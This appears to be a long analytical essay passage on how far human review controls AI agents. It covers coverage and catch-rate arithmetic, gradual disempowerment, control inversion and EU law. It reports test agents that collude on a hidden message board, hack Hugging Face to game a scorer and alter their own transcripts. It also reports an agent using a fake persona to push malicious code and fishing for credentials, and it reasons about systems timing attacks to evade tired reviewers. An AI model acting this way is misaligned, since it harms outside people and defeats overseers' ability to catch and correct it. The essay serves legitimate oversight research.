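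There are several reasons to doubt that tools will inevitably become agents. The loop costs almost nothing, but producing a model that works well in it may take a great deal of money and training. In the ten-step coding experiment, models trained for use as agents did better in the scaffold than the original model. Long projects remain difficult even for the best models. Claude Opus 5 solved 14 of the tasks in *LoLBench*, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed 95 of them with the minimal scaffold. A company has good reason to keep a person involved in work that an agent usually gets wrong.

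Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that highly capable AI need not take the form of a single agent with open-ended goals. People could instead combine many services, each with a defined task and a limited budget and running time. One service might translate a document and another design a circuit. Together, such services could do everything people want from general AI, including developing new services. Some services might be agents, but each would stop when it finished its task.

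This partly answers Gwern's economic argument, because customers mostly want definite results and would pay for a service that delivers them. It protects less against people who connect the services differently. Line 3 of the loop is a bounded service, since the model answers one question and stops. Line 2 turns it into an open-ended agent by repeating the question. A company can add a limit of ten steps or one hour, but that limit is as easy to delete as the approval line, so Drexler's picture depends on people continuing to want the limits.

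The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a different kind of model in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without having goals or trying to please anyone. It could help scientists with research. It could also act as a guardrail for another system by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

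Training may give a model hidden goals. A human reviewer can't solve that problem, but a Scientist AI would address it. Its honest estimates could also make human approval better informed. But someone could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. The agent would have the user's goal rather than one that arose in training. That would be safer if the user meant well, but the agent would still act without anyone's approval. The design is also still being researched, and nobody has yet shown that it can match the most capable agents.

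Companies that run their models on their own servers have more immediate power. They can refuse certain requests, limit how often a customer sends them, or keep the most capable models for customers they trust. They can often recognise an agent, because it sends back the results of commands every few seconds. But they may not be able to tell whether a person approved each command, since a quick click leaves almost no trace in the next request. It is therefore easier for a provider to restrict what agents do than to enforce human review. Providers also earn money when agents run for longer. The change of default shows that a company can decide, for reasons of safety as well as profit, that its customers should approve fewer commands.

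Governments could impose stronger limits, such as the caps on computing power that Aguirre proposes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in places, but insists that the pressure toward agents will remain. The evidence from coding tools doesn't rule out such a slowdown. Coding is the easiest case for agents, because tests give quick feedback and most mistakes are reversible. Airlines, hospitals and banks already keep expensive human checks because law or liability requires them to.

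### When the conversion is cheap

Deleting line 5 takes very little effort when a capable model already exists, the task gives quick feedback, and the person who wants the change controls the scaffold. These conditions hold for a developer who uses a coding assistant to fix ordinary bugs, and for someone with a good open-weight model and a copy of mini-swe-agent. In such cases, knowing that people use a system as an assistant now gives little assurance about how they will use it later, even on the same day.

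Turning an assistant into an agent is expensive when the model cannot yet do the work reliably. A company that wanted an agent to run its payment system unattended for a year could delete the approval line just as easily, but it would then have to pay for the agent's failures or for the training needed to prevent them. This expense falls as models improve, and it protects people only from agents that are too weak to be useful.

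An approval requirement lasts longer if it doesn't depend on the scaffold. Suppose the bank's server blocks any transfer above $10,000 unless a person confirms it on a separate device. Even if the company deletes every approval prompt in its coding assistant, the agent can't make a large transfer alone unless it gains access to the device. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require this kind of human authentication for large transfers, legal registrations and other consequential actions. Someone has to decide in advance which actions need authentication, and the bank's server can require confirmation only for transfers that pass through it.

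## Dangerous actions that no reviewer sees

The bank's confirmation device protects the payment company's money, but it doesn't stop an agent from posting customers' records on a public website or damaging the backups.

Coverage is the share of potentially dangerous actions that meet a human decision before they take effect. Together with the catch rate, it determines how much danger people stop:

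share of dangerous actions stopped = coverage × catch rate

The decision has to be about the action itself. If a manager approves an overnight run and the agent deletes a database at 3 a.m., the deletion counts as uncovered, even if someone reviews the run the next morning.

### A company that approves every answer

Suppose the company that makes the coding assistant has a person approve every output before a customer receives it. The company can truthfully advertise that a human checks everything its AI sends out. But it also trains models by having them attempt millions of tasks, tests what new models can do, and uses agents for its own research, all without a person approving the outputs first. The figures below are invented.

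| Where the model acts | Potentially dangerous actions per month | Does a person approve them first? |
|---|---|---|
| Work for customers | 100 | Yes |
| Training | 300 | No |
| Testing | 400 | No |
| Internal research and engineering | 200 | No |

Coverage is 10 percent, so reviewers see 100 of the 1,000 dangerous actions. If they catch half of those, they stop 50, and perfect reviewers would stop all 100. If the company instead showed half of the dangerous test actions to reviewers who still catch only half of what they see, the total would rise to 150.

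A company can review a small share of all actions and still have high coverage, because most actions, such as searching a file, can do little harm. If it knew exactly which actions were dangerous, it could review one in a hundred and have full coverage. In practice, nobody can calculate coverage precisely, because that would require counting the dangerous actions that nobody saw, and companies mostly discover those when something goes wrong.

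Actions also go unreviewed in ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But training, testing and internal research deserve special attention because AI companies use their newest models there first, often with fewer safeguards than customers get.

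### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

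In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

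Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. The agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task.

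### Where people were and what they saw

People designed the test, launched the runs and answered security alerts. Neither investigation describes anyone approving the agents' commands, and with tens of thousands of agents it would hardly have been possible. OpenAI's staff nevertheless saw parts of the problem several times before they understood it:

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
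| Late May | A team noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were using a message board again in June |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | They shut the service down and fixed known weaknesses; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
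| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Staff investigated, and soon stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Credentials from the investigation matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |

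The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, so OpenAI learned of its part in it a week after it ended. The attack ended without a human decision to stop it. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity to the lack of useful results and to the end of many agents' runs, including the main coordinators'.

Human review therefore covered none of the attack itself, but people did make decisions that affected it, such as restarting the tests on 7 July. By then, responders had known about a message board for ten days, so the company had the information it needed to delay the restart. But OpenAI reports that the board's existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response.

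The warning signs were also ambiguous. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so an alert about suspicious network activity could look like a normal part of the test. Responders treated the takeover of the internal service as a security fault, repaired it, and told the software's maker. That would have been sensible against a single intruder, but it left the agents free to look for other weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the episode as a failure to act on warnings, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response.

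OpenAI already had an automated reviewer that might have helped. It examines riskier actions before they run in the company's coding product for customers, but the test environment did not use it. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records of the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI testing its own product on a known attack, so they probably overstate the reviewer's effectiveness. Still, OpenAI had applied fewer checks to its research model than to the model its customers were using, which was no more capable.

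### What happened during training

The agents' behaviour also came partly from training, where people reviewed even less of what the agents did. OpenAI later reviewed records of the research model's training and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. One agent was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it. The automated grader rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's retrospective reviews covered millions of records, far more than people could have read as they accumulated.

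No single act of cheating in training did much harm, and a reviewer who saw one might reasonably have let it pass. But thousands of rewarded shortcuts together taught the model dangerous habits. A person who later approved its work one action at a time would have been checking a model that had already learned those habits without anyone seeing it happen.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated misreported some of the commands that had run, though only on a small scale. OpenAI found no case in which such tampering changed the logs its graders or monitors finally used, so the two findings may concern different copies of the records. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But if a system can change a transcript, a reviewer who reads every line may still miss what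 the system did.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of events. They had to let OpenAI remove non-public information, though they report no important removals beyond those they mention. They did not examine how OpenAI's staff had responded, so the account of what people noticed, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

### A British test with open internet access

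Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, agents in a British government test also acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

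AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from their sandbox. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look unsolvable by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

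Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days, until AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Once staff knew of the problem, they regained control within an hour by stopping every run.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The agent wrongly concluded that a small open-source project called myNetwork was connected to its target, and proposed adding malicious code to it. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the proposal.

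### Why the refusal worked

Someone with no duty to review the change noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who was looking for projects to contribute to. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then used a second account, under the name of an invented German engineer, to back up its own claim and press the maintainer to accept the change.

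Demir began to doubt his own judgment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he resolved his doubts by running the code in an isolated environment and examining it with Claude. He stood by his warning, and the maintainer closed the proposal for security reasons.

The humans had several advantages. The agent could not add code to the project without the maintainer's approval, and GitHub, which hosts the project, enforced this requirement, so the agent's operators could not have removed it with a setting. Anyone could inspect the code, so Demir had evidence that did not depend on the agent's explanations. He also had only one suspicious change to consider and no deadline. When two apparent experts contradicted him, he tested the code instead of weighing their opinions.

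A developer answering a coding assistant's fiftieth prompt of the day has few of these advantages. Reuters could not reach the maintainer for comment, so it is also unclear whether the maintainer would have found the malicious code alone.

The refusal depended partly on luck, because nobody had assigned Demir to the project. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on human vigilance. Checking the code was also risky, because the agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment when Demir ran it. The agent also emailed developers, apparently to get login details that would let it approve its own change regardless of the maintainer's decision.

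Most of the agent's other actions, such as creating accounts, publishing its own malicious code and sending emails, needed no one's approval. Only its attempt to change another person's project required a human decision, and a person stopped it. The case is good evidence that a person can resist a deceptive agent when the agent can't easily avoid the approval step and the person can inspect the evidence. It is weak evidence of how often people would succeed, because it is one case and a successful attack might have gone unnoticed. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

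### Supervising AI that does AI research

AI companies now use agents for much of the work of building better AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of this work Claude does, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26 percent of research and development was at that level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic relied on AI to help make these ratings. Anthropic reported no full autonomy in any area it measured.

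About 30,000 agents were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran, and in August it blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, and about 50 cases a week reached people.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that the 100,000 flagged transcripts were one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Safety escalation sent roughly one in every one to two million of them to people. Automated coverage on this platform was complete, but people must have reviewed almost no individual actions.

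Hiring more reviewers would do little to change this. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia (2026). If all of them spent 160 hours a month reading agents' decisions, they would have about two seconds for each, compared with the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors took to refuse a claim.

Researchers and engineers also supervise their own agents, so human involvement extends beyond the 50 escalated cases. In October, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce that shows how little time they have for this. By August, agents under employees' direct instruction were working six hours for every hour that a person worked, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026). An employee who only supervised would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work, and one who spent a fifth of the day supervising would have two minutes.

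The study also found that the share of interactive AI sessions devoted to setting up, directing or supervising agents rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. This is a share of sessions, not of employees' time. In an April survey, 20 percent of staff said their job had changed from doing tasks to "managing Claudes", according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026) quotes one engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

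Press accounts disagree about how long non-technical employees would need to read everything their agents write. Infobae reports more than half a working day per week, while Inc. Russia reports half of all working time. The lower figure might be manageable, but the higher one would use up much of the time the agents are supposed to save. Technical staff presumably have more to read.

Agents in these sessions spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. This is partly a good sign for control, because it suggests that people still make many of the decisions. But without the waiting, the sessions would take about a fifth of the time, which adds to the pressure to remove approval steps.

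### What supervision can still do

With so many agents, people have to supervise in some way other than approving actions. A research manager can control what the agents work on by choosing the question, setting a budget, reading the results and stopping the project. A manager who can independently repeat a key experiment may also catch wrong results. But if an agent did the research faithfully while copying data to an outside server, the manager might not notice the copying, because the results could be exactly as expected.

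Random checks are good at finding common problems but often miss rare ones. If people read 30,000 randomly chosen decisions and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one decision in 10,000 is dangerous. In a month with a billion decisions, that would still allow up to about 100,000 dangerous ones.

People can find more dangerous actions by reading what a monitor selects, so their usefulness depends heavily on the monitor. This monitor blocked one in 47,000 decisions, or about 21,000 a month. If all the blocked actions were dangerous, and the monitor caught 89 percent of dangerous actions, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's test, it would have allowed about 2,600 others each month. The true number could be far smaller, because many blocks may be false alarms. It could also be larger, because this monitor and the work it checks differ from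 those in Anthropic's test. To measure how many the monitor misses, people would have to plant dangerous actions or search for them among the actions it allowed.

The power to stop everything is valuable even when reviewers see few of the agents' actions. AISI used it within an hour, and OpenAI eventually shut down its whole family of research models. The agents did not gain permanent control in either case. Stopping is harder when a company depends on the agents for most of its research, and when the people deciding whether to stop have to rely on other agents' reports of what happened.

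### When people approve everything and decide less

Having humans review every action would still not guarantee control if human decisions came to matter less. Suppose the payment company's directors approve every budget, price and contract, all drafted by an AI system. At first they reject a third of the drafts, because their managers can produce alternatives. Ten years later, nobody on the staff can write an alternative, every competitor follows similar advice, and the company loses customers when it rejects a draft. The directors still read each proposal and sign it willingly, but they have little influence over where the company goes.

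Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes able to replace people in most of these roles, and competition rewards whoever makes the replacement.
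3. Voting, buying and other deliberate ways of steering institutions then lose force, and institutions have less reason to look after people they no longer need.
4. Losses spread from one area to another. Economic power influences politics, for example, and both influence culture, so people can't easily use one to repair the others.
5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the change.

The combined effect of AI systems could be a society that runs without much regard for people's wishes, even if each system does just what its user asks and none deceives anyone or pursues a hidden goal. For example, a government could use AI to collect taxes efficiently, and a company could use it to cut costs. Better approval prompts would not prevent this outcome, because each approval could be sensible on its own.

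States that live on oil revenue provide some support for the first step. Many of their governments need little tax from citizens, and political scientists have long debated whether this makes those governments less responsive. But Norway has oil and a strong democracy, which suggests that institutions established before the oil revenue can make a large difference. Pensioners also keep considerable political power without working, but they vote in societies that still depend on other people's labour. Their example may not apply to a society that needs almost no human labour.

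The step about replacement is the most uncertain. At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff after early 2025, and some managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. But the company tripled in size over the last year, and its technical hiring still grew in absolute terms. According to the study, other employers could not copy many of the company's practices. This change in the mix of jobs at one fast-growing company is still far from an economy that does not need people.

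### Would people let it happen?

Critics can reply that people would notice and object well before the change became irreversible. A legislature that still answers to voters could tax AI profits and give every citizen an income, or reserve certain decisions for people. This seems possible and is perhaps the best reason to doubt the argument's conclusion. But voters would need to get such laws passed while they still have enough influence to do so. A country might also hesitate to pass them if it expected rivals without similar laws to overtake it.

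AI could also strengthen people's influence. If everyone had a capable assistant that honestly served their interests, it could explain a 400-page bill, find others with the same concerns and warn them if they were slowly losing power. This possibility weakens Kulveit and colleagues' worry but doesn't remove it. An assistant that serves one person well may advise that person to do what competition rewards, even if everyone would be better off if they all refused. But good assistants could also help people agree to refuse, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

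Another difficulty for the argument is that people could lose their jobs to AI and still keep control through property, as shareholders direct companies in which they do no work. This would protect those who own a lot. For everyone else, protection would depend on how widely ownership is spread and on whether governments keep enforcing the claims of owners who contribute nothing else.

The argument is also hard to test, because the record of approvals can look the same whether people are losing influence or growing more satisfied with good advice. The payment company could learn more by occasionally asking its directors to write a budget before they see the AI's draft. If they no longer can, or if the company never adopts their version over the AI's, their signatures are poor evidence of who is in control. Governments could run similar exercises, though no one has yet established a good measure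 of human influence over a whole society.

### Control Inversion

Aguirre reaches a related conclusion with a different argument in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that superintelligent systems, which would be much faster and more capable than people, would absorb power from their owners instead of giving them more. By his definition, people have meaningful control only if they can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.

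He argues that if a system resisted control, people would face an opponent that thinks faster and plans better, and the limits they set at the start would probably fail eventually. He also argues that people would lose meaningful control of even a cooperative system, because they could not follow its work closely enough to direct it. Competition between companies and countries makes both problems worse by rewarding those who delegate more.

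Aguirre compares the human overseer to a chief executive who is far slower than the company. If the company works 50 times as fast, it gets through the equivalent of 33 days in the 16 hours between Monday evening and Tuesday morning. The executive returns to urgent requests for approval and a summary of a month's decisions, many of which would be hard to undo. Even employees who want to obey have to interpret old instructions for new situations, and after a few weeks their interpretations determine most of the company's direction.

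Anthropic's agents are not superintelligent, and its staff still choose what they work on. But with six agent hours for every human hour, people have to rely on summaries and on other systems to choose what to show them, which is a mild form of the same problem. Whether it grows into the control inversion Aguirre describes depends on how far AI systems' abilities exceed the tools for supervising them. He doesn't claim to have observed a control inversion, and his argument can't be tested directly because it concerns systems that nobody has built.

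People control organisations whose work they could not follow in detail. A president with no scientific training can direct a space agency, and shareholders can replace a board that understands the business much better than they do. Aguirre's opponents can reasonably say that people could control AI in the same way, by setting goals, comparing rival advisers and keeping a few large decisions for themselves. These methods work with human experts partly because the experts think at about the same speed as their supervisors, disagree with one another, and have to obey courts and police that they do not run. Copies of one AI model might differ from human experts in all three respects. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack within days, and most of the agents that found the message board during the attack quickly took part.

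## When a weak check lowers total risk and when it raises it

A reviewer who stops one dangerous action in ten lowers total risk if the payment company would use its coding assistant in the same way without the reviewer. But if the company gives the assistant more work, or riskier work, because a person approves its actions, the reviewer can raise total risk.

### Combining the premises

Multiplying coverage by the catch rate gives the share of dangerous actions that reviewers refuse. The share that people actually stop, *s*, also depends on whether those refusals hold:

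s = coverage × catch rate × hold rate

The hold rate is the share of refusals that prevent the action. A refusal doesn't hold if a manager overrules it or if the assistant gets the same result with a different command.

Suppose 80 percent of the assistant's dangerous commands reach a developer, the developer refuses half of those, and three quarters of the refusals actually stop the command. The developer then stops 30 percent of all dangerous commands. Refusing every dangerous command that reached them would raise this to only 60 percent.

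The examples below use the catch rates from Anthropic's staged test, 13.6 percent for the human testers and 89 percent for the automated classifier. For simplicity, they assume that coverage is full and every refusal holds, so *s* equals the catch rate. They don't estimate the risk from any real system.

| | Check stops 13.6% | Check stops 89% |
|---|---|---|
| One missed action is enough, and the assistant makes ten attempts | Harm almost certain | 69% chance of harm |
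| Harm requires ten approved steps in a row | 23% chance of harm | Almost no chance of harm |
| Growth in use that cancels the benefit of the check | 16% | About ninefold use |

### One missed action or ten approved steps

Some harms need only one action, such as posting customers' records on a public website. If the assistant makes ten independent attempts, a check that stops 89 percent of them has about a 69 percent chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰) of letting at least one through. The check would have to stop about 99 percent of attempts to keep this chance below 10 percent.

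The result depends on what the company does after it catches an attempt. If it shuts the assistant down the first time it catches one, harm occurs only if the reviewer misses the first attempt, and the chance of that is 11 percent. Responding properly to a caught attempt can therefore reduce the risk as much as a large improvement in the catch rate.

Other harms need many steps, and even a poor reviewer is a serious obstacle to them. To copy itself to an outside server, an assistant might have to find a password, rent a machine, move a large file and start a program. If the plan takes ten steps and a reviewer has a 13.6 percent chance of refusing each one, the reviewer stops the plan with probability 1 − 0.864¹⁰, or about 77 percent.

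This calculation assumes that every step looks dangerous and that one refusal ends the plan. If the assistant can try each step up to three times, the chance of stopping it falls from 77 to 2.5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's catches are independent. If the reviewer misses one step because of a false belief about the whole project, they will probably miss the others for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the reviewer catches either every step or none, the chance of stopping the plan is 13.6 percent. Correlation lowers the risk when one miss is enough to cause harm, because the chance of harm is only 11 percent if ten attempts either all succeed or all fail.

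### When people use the system more

Suppose that without a check, *D* dangerous actions would take effect. With the check, people multiply their use of the system by *m*, so the system attempts *mD* dangerous actions and *m*(1 − *s*)*D* take effect. The check raises total risk if

m(1 − s) > 1

At *s* = 13.6 percent, the break-even value of *m* is about 1.16. If a developer would have given the assistant 100 tasks without an approval prompt but gives it 116 with one, the prompt does not reduce risk. If only half of the dangerous actions reach the developer, 7 percent more use cancels the benefit.

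With a strong check, use can grow much more before total risk exceeds what it would be with no check. Suppose the 25 percent rise in code changes that Anthropic reports for teams using its classifier brings 25 percent more dangerous commands. For every 100 that would have run with no check, about 14 would get past the classifier. If human reviewers led to the same growth in use but caught dangerous commands only at the testers' rate, 108 would run, more than with no reviewers.

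The formula counts every dangerous action equally, but a check may also change what people allow a system to do. A company might let the assistant work on live payments only because a developer approves each command. Total risk could then rise even if the assistant ran no more commands than before.

*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), a preprint, shows how growth in the number of cases can outpace improvements in accuracy. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 drug applications a year and wrongly approves one harmful drug. If AI then increases applications to 100,000 a year and better screening cuts the error rate to one in 10,000, the regulator will approve ten harmful drugs a year.

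An increase in total harm isn't always a reason to use less AI. A regulator might reasonably accept it if the extra applications included thousands of useful drugs. But this argument is weaker when a single failure could be irreversible, as when humanity as a whole loses control of AI.

### Systems that choose their moment

The catch rates in these examples come from planted commands, but an AI system working against its overseers could wait until the reviewer was tired. At the 5 percent catch rate that Anthropic's testers had late in a session, a reviewer would stop the ten-step plan 40 percent of the time instead of 77 percent, and using the system about 5 percent more would cancel the check's benefit. If the system found a route that no reviewer watched, *s* would be zero for that route.

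But even a small chance of being caught might deter such a system. If one refusal would lead its owners to shut it down, a 14 percent risk at every step could make waiting the better strategy. The check would then delay the harm. That delay is useful if people improve their defences in the meantime, but less useful if they come to trust the system instead. Nobody has measured coverage, catch rate or hold rate against a system that behaves this way.

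### False assurance

False assurance occurs when people overestimate how much protection a check gives and so use a system more, use it for riskier work or drop other precautions. Greater use alone doesn't prove false assurance. If a company knows its check stops 89 percent of dangerous actions and doubles its use of the assistant, 78 percent fewer dangerous actions take effect than before it added the check.

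*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) hints that people can trust a system too much even when it requires human checks. It tested software for reviewing scientific literature that makes researchers stop at checkpoints. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. However, participants only reported what they would do, and nobody used a version without checkpoints, so the result doesn't show whether the checkpoints increased their trust.

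A better test would randomly assign teams using the same assistant to three groups: one with no approval prompt, one with a prompt, and one with a prompt that is also told its measured catch rate. The teams would decide which work to hand over to the assistant. The difference between the first two groups would estimate *m*. If the third group handed over less than the second, the second had probably been relying on false assurance.

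Without such a test, the best evidence comes from institutions that gave human oversight as a reason for allowing a disputed system.

### Rules that make weak systems acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on them. The stricter policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that most research contradicts this. In one case, London police believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were.

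Green's second argument is that a rule requiring a person to make the final decision can make a faulty system acceptable without making it safe. If an agency can answer worries about the system by promising that a person will decide, it has less reason to fix the system or to ask whether it should use it at all.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court was concerned about errors and bias, and it required judges to use their own discretion and see a list of warnings about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

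Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score may not change a sentence, using it is pointless, and if it may, the court's concerns remain. Judges' discretion may not help much. In several parts of the United States, judges have often detained defendants whom a program recommended for release and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

*Loomis* shows that a human check can be part of the reason an institution permits a system it has doubts about. It doesn't show how much the check increased use of the system, since the court might have allowed COMPAS anyway. Green's survey supports the claim that *m* can exceed 1, but it gives little evidence of how large *m* is because it doesn't compare how much agencies use algorithms with and without oversight rules.

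Green also cites evidence that discretion can help. An evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. He accepts that better design may improve oversight, for example by having people decide before they see the algorithm's advice, and he doesn't want governments simply to remove the human. He wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to get approval from the public or an elected body before using it.

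Green argues that even ideal reviewers would correct a system's mistakes without settling whether it should exist, and would make its purpose harder to challenge. This argument is mainly about injustice, but it also applies to AI agents. A developer can judge every command correctly without deciding whether the company should let an agent run its payment system.

### The moral crumple zone

A human check can also determine who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

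One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one of the key tanks, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but she points out that a pipe involved in the accident had caused trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

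In a later case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, was looking at a television show on her phone. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide. She was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

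Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Experiments only partly support the idea that people blame the nearest human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome when that person had worked with an AI system rather than with another human. But *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people do blame developers, and blame them more when their system discriminates. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one driving study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made a mistake, and another in which they blamed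 automated drivers more.

According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the nearest operator often bears legal liability because that person is the easiest to sue. This can increase risk, because the developer reviewing an AI's commands usually doesn't decide how many to review or how long to spend on each. If that developer takes the blame for a disaster, the managers who do decide have less reason to change anything.

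### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal standard for human oversight, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used for hiring or credit decisions. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside it.

Paragraph 1 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it.

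Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, as appropriate to the circumstances:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise these abilities similarly. Paragraph 5 adds that when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

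The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for others.

Htin criticises such laws for requiring someone to be present without ensuring they can do the job. The criticism is a little unfair to the AI Act, which mentions competence and authority. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, minimum time per decision or maximum caseload. A company could give its reviewers a stop button and a lesson on automation bias without learning whether they notice errors.

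### Twelve mistaken assumptions

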